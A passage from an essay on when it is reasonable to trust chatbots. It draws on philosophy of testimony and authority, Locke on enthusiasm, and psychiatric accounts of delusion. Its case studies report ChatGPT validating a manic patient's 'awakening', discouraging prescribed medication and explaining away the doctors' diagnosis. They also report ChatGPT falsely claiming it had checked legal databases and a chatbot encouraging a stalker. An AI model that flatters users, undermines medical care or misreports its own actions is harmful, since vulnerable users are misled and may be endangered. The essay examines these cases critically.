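Freiman proposes a new category, "AI-testimony". To qualify, an output must state or imply something that can be true or false, an AI must have generated it without a person directly involved, and receiving it must feel much like hearing from a human. A recorded platform announcement and a friend's text message that a phone reads aloud don't qualify, because a person composed them. Freiman holds the people and institutions behind the system responsible for the truth of AI-testimony, but leaves open how to divide that responsibility among them.

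The category describes Ben's situation well but gives him little guidance. Under Freiman's definition, a user gains knowledge if these conditions hold and the statement is true, even if the chatbot is unreliable. A lucky guess about the last train would therefore count as knowledge, which can't be right. Iizuka had made a similar complaint about an earlier version, which didn't explain when the resulting beliefs are justified.

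Weng Hong (2026), in *How is "AI testimony" possible?*, replies to Freiman with a defence of "technological testimony" that doesn't take humans as its standard. *The Turk Is Mechanical, and Yet He Plays* proposes reasoning about AI systems as if they were human testifiers, but only as a model, much as physicists may treat a gas as a collection of tiny balls. Whether or not a chatbot's answer is called testimony, Ben needs some reason to think that this chatbot gets this sort of question right, unless he adopts Reid's default for machines.

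### What is left of the usual checks

With a human speaker, that reason often comes from small signs we hardly notice using. Hume listed several, including the number and character of the witnesses, whether they have an interest in the matter, and whether they speak with hesitation or too much vehemence. *On trusting chatbots* (Magnus 2025) examines five methods people use to assess claims online and concludes that chatbots frustrate most of them. The table combines the two lists.

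| Sign | With a person | With a chatbot |
|---|---|---|
| Sincerity | People usually believe what they say, and may give themselves away when they don't | There may be no belief behind the words to give away |
| Stake | A liar risks shame, and a salesman's commission is a warning | It risks no shame and has no commission, though the company gains if the user comes back |
| Manner | Hesitation suggests doubt | Training shapes the tone, so a guess can sound as sure as a fact |
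| Command of the subject | Someone who talks like a physicist has usually learned some physics | It can reproduce the style even where the content is wrong |
| Plausibility | A wild claim is a reason for doubt | This still works against wild claims, but a plausible one may be a guess |
| Track record | Someone who is right where we can check is probably right a little further on | This works within a subject, and much less well from one subject to another |
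| Agreement | Two people who haven't conferred seldom make the same mistake | This works only if the second answer comes by a different route |

In 2023 a US judge fined two lawyers for citing court decisions that ChatGPT had made up. One of them had asked ChatGPT whether the cases were real, and it replied that it had double-checked them in legal databases, which it had no way to consult. A person who said this would either have checked or be lying, and most people would be nervous about telling a lawyer that lie. ChatGPT's answer showed only that reassurance is a likely reply to that question.

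Magnus wrote the paper in 2023 and 2024, and parts of it have dated. It argues that a chatbot can't be an authority because it represents only how people talk, not the world. Chatbots have since become far more accurate, and many can now search the web and link to their sources. If Ben's chatbot links to the railway's timetable, he can open it and rely on the railway instead of the chatbot.

Greater accuracy doesn't make a chatbot's track record a reliable guide to answers we can't check, though, and may even make it more misleading. When people are right about things we can check, we also trust them on things we can't, because it would be an odd coincidence if their knowledge ended exactly where ours does. Magnus found that ChatGPT could be quite good on a well-known argument in the philosophy of science and then plainly wrong about a closely related thesis that few papers discuss. Someone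 who knew the first topic and tested the chatbot on it would have wrongly trusted it on the second. If a chatbot has handled somebody's spreadsheets perfectly for two years, that record covers only spreadsheets. On questions such as what a neighbour is secretly thinking, it may have no record at all, since nobody finds out whether the answers were right.

Hume's advice about extraordinary claims carries over best to chatbots, because it concerns the claim rather than the speaker. The more unusual the reported event, the stronger the testimony needs to be. He quoted a Roman saying about Cato, who was famous for his honesty: "I should not believe such a story were it told me by Cato." A user who remembers this can reject a supposed message from another dimension without knowing anything about language models. But applying the advice requires a sense of what is unusual, which a person may lose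 when becoming ill.

### Asking the same chatbot twice

Ben is careful, so he asks again in a new chat. The chatbot answers "10.40" again, and he now feels that he has two separate pieces of evidence.

If he had asked two strangers on opposite sides of the pub, he would have been right. Each could be mistaken, but there are many wrong times, and the two would be unlikely to give the same one by accident. The most likely explanation for their agreement is that 10.40 is the time on the board. Reid thought such agreement could make testimony almost irresistible, provided the witnesses had not colluded.

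Two chats with the same chatbot share nearly all their sources of error. If the first answer came from an old timetable in the training text, the second probably did too. A second answer adds support only to the extent that it could have come out differently if the first was wrong. A later section works through the numbers.

The second answer can be even weaker evidence, depending on how Ben asks. If he asks again in the same chat, the model generates its reply from text that includes the first answer. If he writes "It's 10.40, isn't it?", he has supplied the answer himself. Even in a new chat, the first answer may influence the second, since some chatbots now draw on earlier conversations.

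Repeating the question does have one good use. If the second chat gives "10.10", at least one answer is wrong, and Ben knows not to rely on either. If it gives the same time as the first, that mainly shows that the chatbot is consistent, and it could be consistently wrong. Magnus thinks that consulting several chatbots is hardly better than consulting one. That seems a little harsh if one of them has looked up tonight's timetable and the others haven't, though the useful evidence then comes from the timetable. Ben could also ask the barman, who may well know the train time from experience.

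### A patient with two opinions

A man in London faced a much harder choice between sources. Shah and Morrin's case report describes him as in his 30s, with no psychiatric history. He had taken psilocybin (the active drug in magic mushrooms), ketamine, cocaine and alcohol at a recreational event. By the time his partner and friend went with him to an emergency department, he had been behaving strangely for about a week and had slept a total of about five hours in six nights. He believed that his brain had been rewired and perfected and that scientists should study it.

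The doctors diagnosed a drug-induced manic episode with psychotic features and prescribed the antipsychotic olanzapine. During the week the man had been talking at length to ChatGPT (GPT-4o), which described the same experience as a spiritual awakening and discouraged him from taking olanzapine. He refused the medication and said the chatbot's advice was one influence on his decision.

The transcript he gave Shah and Morrin shows the chatbot's side of the disagreement. When he asked whether he had "completed life", it replied that he had "completed Level 1 of Enlightenment". When he asked whether he had created a parallel universe, it answered that he might be "at the frontier of human consciousness right now". It also gave sensible advice, telling him to get enough sleep, not to leave his job without a plan, and not to release an unedited two-hour recording of his thoughts. This advice may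 well have made the rest more credible, since a source that sometimes says no doesn't seem to be flattering the user.

The man had reasons to trust the chatbot. He wrote afterwards that he had used AI reliably at home and at work for several years and had come to see it as "a trustful source". This track-record check failed, as Magnus's example would suggest, because years of good answers at work are no evidence that it can tell whether a sleepless man is manic. He also asked the chatbot whether its answers were correct. It replied that they were "correct for your situation", citing what he had told it, what it had observed and modern neuroscience, and wrote of "a deep care for you". Like the lawyer, he was asking a source to confirm its own reliability, and people who already trust a source tend to find its reassurance convincing.

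The doctors' diagnosis should have led the man to doubt the chatbot's account, but the chatbot gave him reasons to dismiss it. It wrote that from the outside, "without the full context of your inner awakening", his state could look like mania or psychosis, and that systems "react instead of understand". These claims would make the diagnosis weak evidence if they were true, but their only support was the chatbot's word and the man's own feeling, both of which the diagnosis had put in doubt.

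Its answer about mania was cleverer. It wrote that mania usually brings a loss of insight, whereas he was "checking in, wanting care". That is true of mania in general, but asking about mania doesn't prove that someone has insight. The doctors who examined him found that he had limited insight, mainly into his insomnia.

The evidence on the doctors' side was much stronger, and most of it was available to him. They had examined him in person, could hear how fast he was speaking and see how agitated he was, and were trained to interpret those signs. They were also answerable for their advice, so on the assurance view their word gave him a kind of reason for belief that the chatbot's did not. His partner and his friend, who were not psychiatrists but had known him before, had separately noticed that something was wrong.

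The chatbot had only his messages to go on, so when it confirmed the awakening he described, it was repeating his own claim in better prose. Its agreement was no more independent evidence than Ben's second chat was. Hume's test also favours the doctors' account, because several drugs and very little sleep are a far more likely explanation than a new stage of human consciousness.

Another source was easily available to the man. He reports that a different language model, given the same prompt, suggested he speak to a doctor or other healthcare professional. He doesn't say when he tried this. If he tried it during the episode, the disagreement between the two models was itself a reason to doubt the first answer, since it showed that the answer depended on which product he had opened.

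He therefore had enough information to judge the chatbot's claims, but he was in a poor state to use it. He describes the psychosis as "like trying to explain a dream, whilst still in the dream", and at the time he believed he was thinking more clearly than ever. In Iizuka's formula, his chance of judging correctly had fallen sharply on the subject where he most needed it. His trust in the chatbot was unjustified on any of the accounts of testimony, but that hardly means he was to blame for it.

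The case doesn't show that the chatbot made him ill, because the drugs are the more likely cause. The outcome also doesn't prove that all the medical advice was right. During a later stay in a private hospital, when he had the mental capacity to decide, he refused olanzapine again and recovered without it. But by then he had slept, had taken olanzapine for a time and was getting other treatment. When he first refused it, doctors judged that he was at risk of accidentally harming himself or others and detained him under the Mental Health Act.

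Because he couldn't weigh the two sources, his family restricted his access to his laptop and the hospital wrote "no ChatGPT" into his care plan. Over two weeks on the ward, his sleep returned to normal and his grandiose ideas faded, but he was also taking olanzapine by then, so it's unclear how much the restriction helped. He later agreed to continue the restriction at home.

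## Deferring without checking, and claims to speak for God

The man in London let ChatGPT's account of his condition replace the doctors' diagnosis and his partner's worry. Deferring like this is not always a mistake. Someone who asks a pharmacist whether two medicines are safe together doesn't usually weigh the answer against her own opinion, and she would do worse if she tried. Philosophers have worked out fairly exact conditions for when deferring is reasonable.

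### Letting another judgement replace one's own

The legal philosopher Joseph Raz gave an account of authority in *The Morality of Freedom* (1986), mainly to explain when governments have it. One of his examples is an arbitrator. Two neighbours who take a quarrel to her expect her to consider the reasons that already applied to them, such as who paid for the fence. Once she has decided, her decision replaces those reasons, which Raz called preemption. If the neighbours added her decision to their reasons and weighed everything again, there would have been no point in asking her. Preemption is normally justified when following the authority helps people act on the reasons that apply to them better than judging for themselves would.

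Linda Zagzebski extended this account to belief in *Epistemic Authority* (2012). On her view, another person's belief has authority for me if I conscientiously judge that I am more likely to reach the truth by believing what she believes than by working it out myself. Her belief then replaces my own reasons. Baril explains in a review of the book, also titled *Epistemic Authority*, that if the authority had believed the opposite, I would have had just as much reason to believe the opposite. Zagzebski counts even thermometers and GPS systems as authorities, so her account doesn't exclude a chatbot for being a machine.

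Her main argument comes from an example of Raz's about selling shares. Suppose an expert is right 90 times in 100 about whether to sell, her client is right 70 times in 100, and their mistakes are unrelated. Both are right in 63 cases and both are wrong in 3. They disagree in the other 34, and the expert is right in 27 of those. If the client always follows the expert, he is right 90 times, but if he follows his own judgment in half of the disagreements, he is right only 80 times.

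Keren, in *Zagzebski on Authority and Preemption in the Domain of Belief*, thinks always following the expert works for shares but not for beliefs. The client has to either sell or keep the shares, whereas someone deciding what to believe can also suspend judgement. If the client believes the expert only when he independently agrees with her, he ends up with 63 true beliefs and 3 false ones, which is 27 fewer true beliefs and 7 fewer false ones than if he always followed her. He would do worse this way in a pub quiz, but much better if the errors would be beliefs such as that a neighbour is a spy.

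Keren also objects that a source can be more reliable than the person consulting it and still be unreliable. In his example, Al is very likely to be wrong about some question, and he knows that Sue, a student, is only slightly less likely to be wrong. Al would do better by copying Sue, but that hardly justifies believing her. Zagzebski accepts that her condition needs qualifying for such cases. Keren's solution is to require that Al have grounds for thinking Sue has good reasons of her own. An expert can't make a claim true by announcing it, in the way that a government can create a duty to drive on the left by ordering people to do so. She can only pass on the support she already has. If a chatbot has no grounds for telling a user that he has a mission, being told so gives him no grounds for believing it.

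A source may also be able to work out the right answer and still not give it. McMyler, in *Epistemic Authority, Preemption, and Normative Power*, notes that Zagzebski's first cases concern trust in how somebody forms beliefs. For trust in what somebody says, she also requires reason to think the speaker is sincere. A doctor with excellent judgement may still soften bad news. Similarly, a sycophantic model might be able to see the flaws in a business plan and praise it anyway, so a high exam score doesn't show that it will be frank with somebody who is hoping for a particular answer.

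Zagzebski also states her condition in terms of self-reflection instead of truth. In *Trust in Others and Self-Trust* (2017), she writes that our only test of a belief is whether it survives conscientious reflection on all our conscious states, "now and in the future". For someone becoming manic, present reflection is a poor safeguard, because a grandiose idea may survive any amount of it. The London man's ideas did not survive later reflection, but that came too late to help him decide about the olanzapine.

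### When an authority says something monstrous

Jennifer Lackey, who devised the example of the creationist teacher, thinks preemption is dangerous. Suppose a congregation has good reason to trust its pastor on moral questions, and he announces that disabled children don't deserve medical care. Most people would reject this claim because of its content. But if the congregation's members have replaced their own reasons with his view, and their reason for believing him doesn't depend on what he says, they seem to have no grounds for rejecting it. Lackey thinks they should treat an expert's word as evidence, often very strong evidence, and weigh it with everything else they know.

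Lackey later added the case of an American gynaecologist who used his medical standing to assault patients over about 30 years. Such a doctor might tell a patient that what he is doing is standard practice. Lackey argues that if his word replaces the patient's own reasons about medical procedure, she is rationally required to believe him.

In *Epistemic Authorities, Preemption and Predatory Behavior*, Hexsel defends a narrower form of preemption, adapted from the philosophers Jan Constantin and Thomas Grundmann. The expert's view replaces only the layperson's evidence in the expert's field, and only if the layperson has no reason to think the expert overlooked it. The patient can therefore still use everything she knows about assault and about liars. Hexsel also points out that the rule concerns what the expert believes. The doctor doesn't believe his own statement, and once his behaviour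 gives the patient reason to suspect that, she has no expert opinion to defer to.

Lackey had suggested a simpler safeguard, which is to follow the expert unless one is sure the expert is wrong. Grundmann replied that laypeople are often sure of things that are false, sometimes because they know so little about the subject. Lackey's rule would let a man who is certain that his medication is poison ignore his doctor. *Making sense of epistemic authority* (2025) considers what duties we might still have towards experts if preemption is wrong.

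The narrower version seems to handle the gynaecologist's case, but the pastor's is harder because morality is supposed to be his field. Perhaps nobody has that kind of authority over whether a child deserves care. Hexsel says that even philosophers lack it in philosophy, because most of them probably don't have a substantial number of true beliefs about their subject.

Deferring to a chatbot is less risky when its authority is limited to one field. When Maria defers on salaries alone, she is at the mild level of the scale used by Sharma and colleagues. She still has her own judgement about her family and her conscience, so she can recognise an outrageous answer. At the severe level, the chatbot's authority may have no such limit. Someone who defers to it on every question has given up the outside knowledge that Hexsel's patient relies on, so Lackey's objection applies in full.

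Even harmless deference can have a drawback. In *Epistemic Authority, Preemptive Reasons, and Understanding* (2015), Christoph Jäger argues against replacing all of one's earlier reasons with an authority's opinion. A student who has followed a proof seems to lose something if she now believes the theorem only because her teacher does.

### How a novice can find an expert

Before deferring to someone, I need to know that they are better than I am at answering the question, which is difficult if I know nothing about the subject. In "Experts: Which Ones Should You Trust?" (2001), Alvin Goldman asked how a novice could choose between two experts who disagree. He considered the arguments they give, whether other experts agree with them, their credentials, their possible biases and their track records.

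A novice can seldom judge the arguments directly, because they rely on facts only specialists know. But she may notice that one expert answers every objection quickly and smoothly while the other struggles, and Goldman allowed that this could be indirect evidence of expertise. The London man's chatbot had a ready reply to his doctors, but this is very weak evidence of expertise because a chatbot can produce a fluent answer to almost any objection, on either side.

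Counting supporters can also mislead. Goldman imagined a guru whose followers believe whatever he tells them. However many followers there are, their agreement adds no evidence beyond his word, for much the same reason that Ben's second chat added so little to the first.

Goldman thought that track records might be a novice's best evidence, and he explained how novices can use them. Few people can follow an astronomer's calculations, but anyone can see whether a predicted eclipse happens. Similarly, a person who knows nothing about air conditioning can tell whether a repair worked. To decide whether to defer to a chatbot, a user can therefore ask what observable result would show whether its answer is right, and how often its answers to similar questions have passed that test.

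### Where deference is warranted

Medicine now has tests of this kind. Microsoft's "Building Medical Superintelligence" describes its October 2026 study in *Science* of an AI system called MAI-DxO. The system and a group of generalist physicians worked through simulated cases by asking questions and ordering tests. On very hard cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine*, MAI-DxO was right 83 per cent of the time, against 36 per cent for physicians with reference materials. On more typical emergency cases, it scored 80 per cent and the physicians 47 per cent.

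A physician who adopted the system's diagnosis in every hard case would have been right more than twice as often. This meets Zagzebski's condition, and unlike Sue, the system also did well in its own right, because 83 per cent is a good score on such cases. It was still wrong in about one hard case in six, so it makes sense to do a cheap test before operating if one could settle the diagnosis.

That justification applies only in conditions like those in the study, where the system could ask for the information it needed and get it. Someone who types three symptoms into an ordinary chatbot without mentioning how much they drink is using a different product and giving it much worse information.

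Mathematics can require even less trust. A proof checker such as Lean is a program that accepts a proof only if every step follows from the rules. On 6 October 2026, OpenAI posted 722 mathematical manuscripts by an unreleased model. About 45 per cent came with proof code that a computer can check, according to the Xena Project's "...and the proof is checked in Lean" (November 2026). A reader still has to confirm that the formal statement matches the manuscript's claim. After that, the proof is valid even if the model found it by luck, so the reader relies on the checker instead of deferring to the model.

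Where there is no such code, someone has to check the argument or take it on trust. Retraction Watch reported in October 2026, in "OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts...", that OpenAI withdrew the three because of a sign error. Mathematicians can find mistakes like this because they agree on what counts as a mistake and can look for one.

### Destiny, hidden enemies and the will of God

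Someone who hears about these results could reasonably conclude that AI is better than they are at many things, and might then ask a chatbot whether their neighbour is plotting against them.

That question has a true answer, but the chatbot cannot find it. MAI-DxO could order a blood test, whereas the chatbot has only the account of a person who already suspects the neighbour. A more intelligent chatbot might notice that the account was unconvincing, but it still couldn't find out what the neighbour was doing. The chatbot is also unlikely to build up a track record on such questions, because someone who moves house to escape an imaginary plot will probably never learn that it was imaginary.

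Predictions about a person's destiny are usually too vague to be proven wrong. "You will do something great" could still come true for as long as the person is alive, so there is no set date on which to check it, as there is for a predicted eclipse.

People don't even agree on how to test a claim about God's will. A chatbot can be a good source on what Calvin taught about vocation, because the reader can check its answer against Calvin's writings. But the chatbot can't work out from theology alone what God wants this particular reader to do next.

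Training probably makes the difference larger. Developers can check a model's proofs and diagnoses and reward the correct ones, but nobody can check an answer about destiny, so its reward is more likely to depend on whether people liked it. We should therefore expect a model's medical answers to improve without any matching improvement in its prophecies.

### Locke on people who are sure

John Locke discussed claims to speak for God in Book IV of *An Essay concerning Human Understanding*, written a few decades after the English Civil War, which had produced many self-declared prophets. One chapter is about faith and reason. Another, "Of Enthusiasm", which he added to the fourth edition in 1700, is about people who think God speaks to them directly and so believe they don't need reasons.

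Locke was a Christian and had no doubt that anything God reveals is true. But he thought we first have to establish that God revealed it, and that this was a question for reason: "whether it be a divine revelation or no, reason must judge". He accused enthusiasts of arguing in a circle, because they believe the message on the grounds that it is a revelation, and take it for a revelation because they believe it so strongly. "They are sure, because they are sure", he wrote. Strength of conviction can't show that a message came from God, since people with opposite beliefs may be equally convinced. Locke's example was St Paul, who sincerely thought he was doing right when he persecuted the Christians.

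Trent Dougherty reads Locke as treating faith as belief on the authority of an expert, much as we might believe a traveller about the Great Wall of China. On this reading, deferring to God would be entirely reasonable, because nobody could be a better expert. But the novice still faces Goldman's problem of identifying the expert, which here means finding out whether the speaker is God.

Locke also wrote that our confidence in a revealed claim should be no higher than the evidence that it is a revelation and that we have understood it. Modern notation makes the point clearer. Let *r* be the probability that a message comes from God and means what the hearer thinks it means, and let *q* be the probability that the claim is true if it doesn't. Since God makes no mistakes, the hearer's confidence in the claim should be:

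*r* + (1 − *r*)*q*

Suppose a woman reads on her screen that she will one day rule the country. Without a revelation, the chance of this is practically zero, so *q* is negligible and her confidence should be about *r*. If there is one chance in a thousand that the message is from God, there is about one chance in a thousand that she will rule. Her certainty that God never lies doesn't change this, and her feeling of conviction doesn't either, unless people have that feeling more often when God has really spoken.

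Locke thought an outward sign could raise *r*. Moses saw a bush burn without being consumed and heard a voice from it, and God also turned his rod into a serpent so that he could prove his mission to others. Without a sign, a believer could at least compare the message with scripture and reason. Locke allowed that revelation could teach us things reason can't discover, such as that the dead will rise, and that it could outweigh mere probabilities. But he thought it could never overturn what we plainly know, because we can never be as sure that the message came from God as we are of what it contradicts.

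### Whether faith without prior proof could cover a chatbot

Many religious philosophers think that Locke demanded too much. William Alston pointed out in *Perceiving God* (1991) that we can't show our senses to be reliable without using them, yet it is still reasonable to trust them as long as nothing counts against them. He argued that Christians may trust experiences in which God seems present to them in the same way. Alvin Plantinga argued in *Warranted Christian Belief* (2000) that if God exists and designed people to form true beliefs about him in suitable circumstances, those beliefs can be knowledge without a supporting argument. Critics replied that believers in the Great Pumpkin, from the *Peanuts* cartoons, could defend their belief the same way. Plantinga answered that accepting some beliefs without argument doesn't commit anyone to accepting all of them.

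Baril explains that Zagzebski also thinks a whole religious community can be an epistemic authority for believers, even if that community is far away in time and place.

A believer might add that God spoke through Balaam's donkey, so he could speak through a language model. That is hard to refute, even for someone who knows how the model works. But Alston was defending an established practice, in which generations of people have compared their experiences and developed ways of rejecting false ones, such as checking them against scripture and watching how the person behaves afterwards. A private conversation with a chatbot has no such shared history or tests. Psychiatrists make a related distinction when they exclude beliefs shared by a religious community from the definition of delusion.

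A user may feel God's presence while reading a chatbot's answer, and Alston's argument could apply to that feeling, but the answer itself is a report. Locke distinguished an original revelation, which God gives directly to a person, from a traditional one, which that person passes on to others in words. A chatbot's statement of God's plan for a user resembles a traditional revelation, but no prophet received the original. The user also has a strong reason to doubt the statement, because the same model would readily give somebody else a different plan.

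At most, then, the religious reply might apply to a person who finds a chatbot's sentence striking and takes it to their community to be tested like any other supposed message. The justification would come from the community's tests, whether the sentence came from a chatbot or a novel.

### Brett Dadig and "God's plan"

On 19 March 2026, Brett Dadig, a 31-year-old from Whitehall, near Pittsburgh, pleaded guilty in federal court to 11 counts of cyberstalking, interstate stalking and interstate threats. The court heard that he harassed and threatened 11 women from five states between May and November 2025, according to the U.S. Attorney's Office's *Whitehall Borough Resident Pleads Guilty to 11 Counts of Cyberstalking, Interstate Stalking* (2026). He turned up uninvited at their homes and workplaces, published their names and locations, and talked about breaking their jaws and burning down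 gyms. Two of the women had protection orders against him, and WPXI reports that he also pleaded guilty to violating those.

The 14-count indictment went further than the plea. It alleged that Dadig relied on a chatbot's advice when he tried to meet women at gyms, according to the U.S. Attorney's Office's *Whitehall Borough Resident Charged with Cyberstalking, Interstate Stalking and Threats* (2025). Ward reports in *Indictment says accused cyberstalker blames ChatGPT for condoning behavior* that the indictment also alleged he "viewed ChatGPT's responses as encouragement to continue his harassing behavior". Prosecutors didn't need to prove either allegation to convict him of stalking, so his guilty plea doesn't establish them.

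What ChatGPT wrote is even less certain, because much of what the indictment says about its replies comes from Dadig's own statements. He said on his podcast that he used it as his "therapist" and "best friend". CBS News' *Self-proclaimed Pittsburgh influencer pleads guilty to stalking 11 women* reports the best-known remark, about God's plan, as something Dadig said ChatGPT had told him. Court Watch's *ChatGPT Told a Violent Stalker to Embrace the Haters, Indictment Says* has the fullest quotations, but they include little of his side of the conversation apart from questions about his future wife, such as "where the hell is she at?" It is therefore unclear what he typed to get the other answers or whether he mentioned the protection orders. Another religious phrase from the case, "God's assassin", was Dadig's name for himself.

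The table applies Goldman's test to the main remarks.

| What ChatGPT told him, according to Dadig or the indictment | What could have checked it |
|---|---|
| His podcast was creating "haters", which meant money | His earnings |
| His future wife would be fit, and he might meet her at a gym | Very little, since there was always another gym to try |
| He should keep messaging women and going where the "wife type" gathers | The women's answers |
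| God's plan was for him to build a "platform" and stand out | Nothing that he or ChatGPT could look up |

The women clearly rejected Dadig. According to the indictment, as Ward describes it, he met one of them at an event in June and called her his "future wife". He used her phone to send her parents a picture and tell them he was excited to be their future son-in-law. She stopped communicating with him within weeks and obtained an emergency protection order in August. He was arrested twice for violating it.

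Dadig also said ChatGPT had told him that his critics were making him sharper and giving him a voice "that can't be ignored". If he took this seriously, it would have been the most harmful of the remarks, because he could then see any objection as a sign of success, including a woman's refusal, a ban from a gym or even a court order. A person who accepts such a claim is doing more than deferring to a chatbot on one question, because he also has a reason to ignore whatever might correct him.

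Dadig's religious claims fit Locke's description of enthusiasts. When they feel a strong urge to do something odd, Locke wrote, "that impulse is concluded to be a call or direction from heaven". Dadig already had a podcast and wanted a wife, and the plan he attributed to God was that he should carry on. That suggests the chatbot strengthened or excused what he was doing more than it gave him the idea, although the gym advice may have influenced where he looked. That advice is fairly ordinary for someone who wants to meet an athletic partner, and his crimes lay in what he did to the women he met.

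His lawyer, Christopher Capozzi, gave another explanation. He said that Dadig had bipolar disorder, had been severely depressed for much of 2024 and had become manic in 2025, when he spent excessively, travelled compulsively and had grandiose thoughts. TribLive reported that Dadig was in hospital in Florida three times that autumn and was taking psychiatric medication by the time of the plea. Capozzi said he wasn't trying to minimise what his client had done or the fear the women had experienced. If the defence's account is right, mania could explain the travelling, the belief that God had a plan for him and why he found ChatGPT's encouragement so convincing, so the illness and the chatbot may both have contributed.

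The court had scheduled sentencing for 9 July, and the federal guidelines recommended 41 to 51 months in prison. WPXI's *Convicted cyberstalker sentenced to years in prison for harassing women online* (2026) reported on 21 October that the judge had sentenced Dadig to nearly four years and called his behaviour "profound, outrageous, and inexcusable".

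## How delusions form and what a chatbot adds

Brett Dadig's belief that God had a plan for him might have been a religious conviction, a symptom of mania or an excuse. The psychiatric definition of a delusion is meant to separate delusions from other strong beliefs, but it works least well on claims like his.

### What counts as a delusion

The American diagnostic manual, DSM-5-TR, defines delusions as fixed beliefs that don't change in light of conflicting evidence. The World Health Organization's manual, ICD-11, adds that they must not be "culturally normative", as a comparison by Au Yeung and colleagues shows. A Catholic may be certain that bread becomes the body of Christ, and no laboratory result would change her mind. But her belief isn't a delusion, because she learned it from her church and shares it with many other people.

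The exception is harder to apply to a private revelation. Suppose the same woman says an angel told her to found a hospital. Her church teaches that angels have spoken to people, so this type of belief is normal in her culture, but nobody else believes that an angel spoke to her. If psychiatrists excused only beliefs that other people share, they would have to diagnose most founders of religions who had no followers yet. But excusing every belief of a familiar religious type would lead them to miss mania in devout patients.

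Nielsen and Osler (2026), in *Rethinking AI Psychosis*, doubt that the standard definition can separate delusions from religious experience, superstition or conspiracy theories. Psychiatrists have traditionally looked for certainty, resistance to argument and impossible content, but a delusion can lack any of these. It can even be true, as when a man concludes from the colour of a neighbour's car that his wife is unfaithful, and she happens to be.

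Nielsen and Osler prefer an older approach based on a wider change in how someone lives. A person with psychosis loses the common ground that lets other people understand them, and can't see how odd their view looks to others. Psychiatrists treat this as an illness only if the person is also distressed or has difficulty functioning. On this approach, it matters a good deal whether the woman discusses the angel with her priest and turns up for work, or stops sleeping and decides the priest is an impostor.

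### Ordinary events that seem important

Psychosis often begins with a feeling that something is going on, before the person has any definite belief about what. In 2003 the psychiatrist Shitij Kapur proposed an explanation based on dopamine, a chemical messenger that helps the brain mark events as important. If the brain releases dopamine at the wrong moments, a number plate or a stranger's cough can seem full of meaning. Kapur called this aberrant salience, and he saw the delusion as the person's attempt to explain the feeling. Antipsychotic drugs block dopamine and so weaken the feeling, which would explain why some patients say early in treatment that the idea is still there but bothers them less.

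A chatbot could contribute to both the feeling and the explanation. Over thousands of messages, some of its phrases will match a private memory or something in that day's news, and a person in this state may take the match for a sign. If they ask what the number plate means, the chatbot can offer an answer within seconds. Olisaeloka, Nunez and colleagues (2026) suggest in *Artificial intelligence (AI) psychosis* that long chatbot conversations can themselves lead people to find deep personal meaning in neutral information, especially if they are alone and tired. They had no new data to test this proposed mechanism.

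### Conclusions from little evidence

Plenty of people have an uncanny feeling now and then and think no more of it. To find out why others accept a strange explanation, psychologists have used a test with two jars of beads. One jar holds 85 red beads and 15 blue ones, and the other holds 15 red and 85 blue. The experimenter secretly picks a jar and shows the participant beads from it one at a time, until the participant feels sure which jar it is. After one red bead, there is an 85 per cent chance that it is the mostly red jar. After two, the chance is:

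0.85² ÷ (0.85² + 0.15²) ≈ 97 per cent

In many studies, around half of the people with delusions decided after one or two beads, while most people without a mental illness asked for more. This suggests that people with delusions are satisfied with less evidence, not that they reason badly about beads, since being 97 per cent sure is a sensible point at which to stop. Deciding early is riskier in ordinary life, where there are more than two possible explanations and the right one may not have occurred to the person yet.

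A chatbot could help by listing explanations the person hadn't considered. If it only elaborates on the one they suggested, each new detail may feel like another red bead. But the detail just describes the bead they already had, so their confidence should stay at 85 per cent.

### Lost sleep and isolation

The evidence that poor sleep contributes to psychotic experiences is unusually good because researchers have changed people's sleep and observed the effect. In a trial published in 2017, Daniel Freeman and colleagues randomly assigned 3,755 students with insomnia to receive an online treatment for it or not. The treated students slept better and had slightly less paranoia and fewer hallucinations.

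A chatbot will keep discussing a hidden code at three in the morning for as long as the user does, so the user can lose more sleep than they would with a friend, who would eventually want to go back to bed. But lost sleep doesn't explain every case. The smartwatch of the Danish student who became manic while writing his thesis recorded that he generally slept about eight hours a night, although his family thought he was sleeping less than usual.

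Isolation matters because other people often correct us without meaning to. When they look puzzled or change the subject, we realise that an idea sounds strange. Hudon and Stip (2025), in *Delusional Experiences Emerging From AI Chatbot Interactions or “AI Psychosis”*, argue that lonely people may come to rely on a chatbot for company and so lose this correction. Some people with psychosis read too many intentions into what others do, and Hudon and Stip suggest these people may be especially likely to see a mind behind a chatbot's replies.

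Nielsen and Osler add that, unlike a hermit, someone isolated in this way may not feel alone. They may feel that they are testing their ideas against another point of view, when the chatbot's replies mostly follow their own. Nielsen and Osler call the result "existential drift", in which a person still feels part of the shared world while living in an increasingly private one. They don't regard it as psychosis in itself, and it need not involve any delusion.

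### Vulnerability and stress

In 1977 Joseph Zubin and Bonnie Spring proposed that people differ in how vulnerable they are to psychosis, and that an episode begins when stress is more than a person can cope with. Vulnerability may come from genes, early trauma or habits of thought, and stress may come from a bereavement or a week without sleep.

Suppose, using invented numbers, that an episode begins when a person's vulnerability and stress add up to at least 10 points. Anna has 3 points of vulnerability and 4 of stress, and Clare has 6 and 3. Both then start talking to a chatbot late into the night, which adds 2 points of stress to each. Anna reaches 9 and stays well, but Clare reaches 11 and becomes ill. Clare would not have become ill that month without the chatbot, yet it added only 2 of her 11 points. Her family could reasonably blame the chatbot while her doctor blamed her vulnerability,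 even if they agreed on all the facts.

A chatbot might also reduce the total, for instance by easing someone's loneliness or persuading them to see a doctor. Hudon and Stip, who apply the model to chatbots, say they aren't making a causal claim. They suggest testing whether more hours of use, particularly at night, are followed by more symptoms in already vulnerable people. If the model is right, studies that average over all users could easily miss the effect, because most users are more like Anna.

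### Delusions that two people share

In 1877 the French psychiatrists Charles Lasègue and Jules Falret described *folie à deux*, or madness shared by two, in which a person with a psychotic illness passes a delusion on to someone close to them. They thought it required a dominant partner, a long time living together in isolation, and a story plausible and welcome enough for the other person to accept. The second person often recovers after the two separate.

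Hudon and Stip are among several writers who describe a "digital folie à deux", or shared delusion, between a user and a chatbot. The comparison fits the user's isolation, since nobody else hears the conversation, but it fits the roles less well. Nielsen and Osler object that a chatbot isn't insane and so has no illness to pass on, while the user often has problems beyond one absurd idea picked up from somebody else. The user also tends to bring the belief, so the user looks like the dominant partner and the chatbot like the one who goes along with it. If so, taking the chatbot away would remove a source of encouragement, but the user would still have the delusion. Neither DSM-5 nor ICD-11 keeps shared delusion as a separate diagnosis.

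### Two centuries of machines

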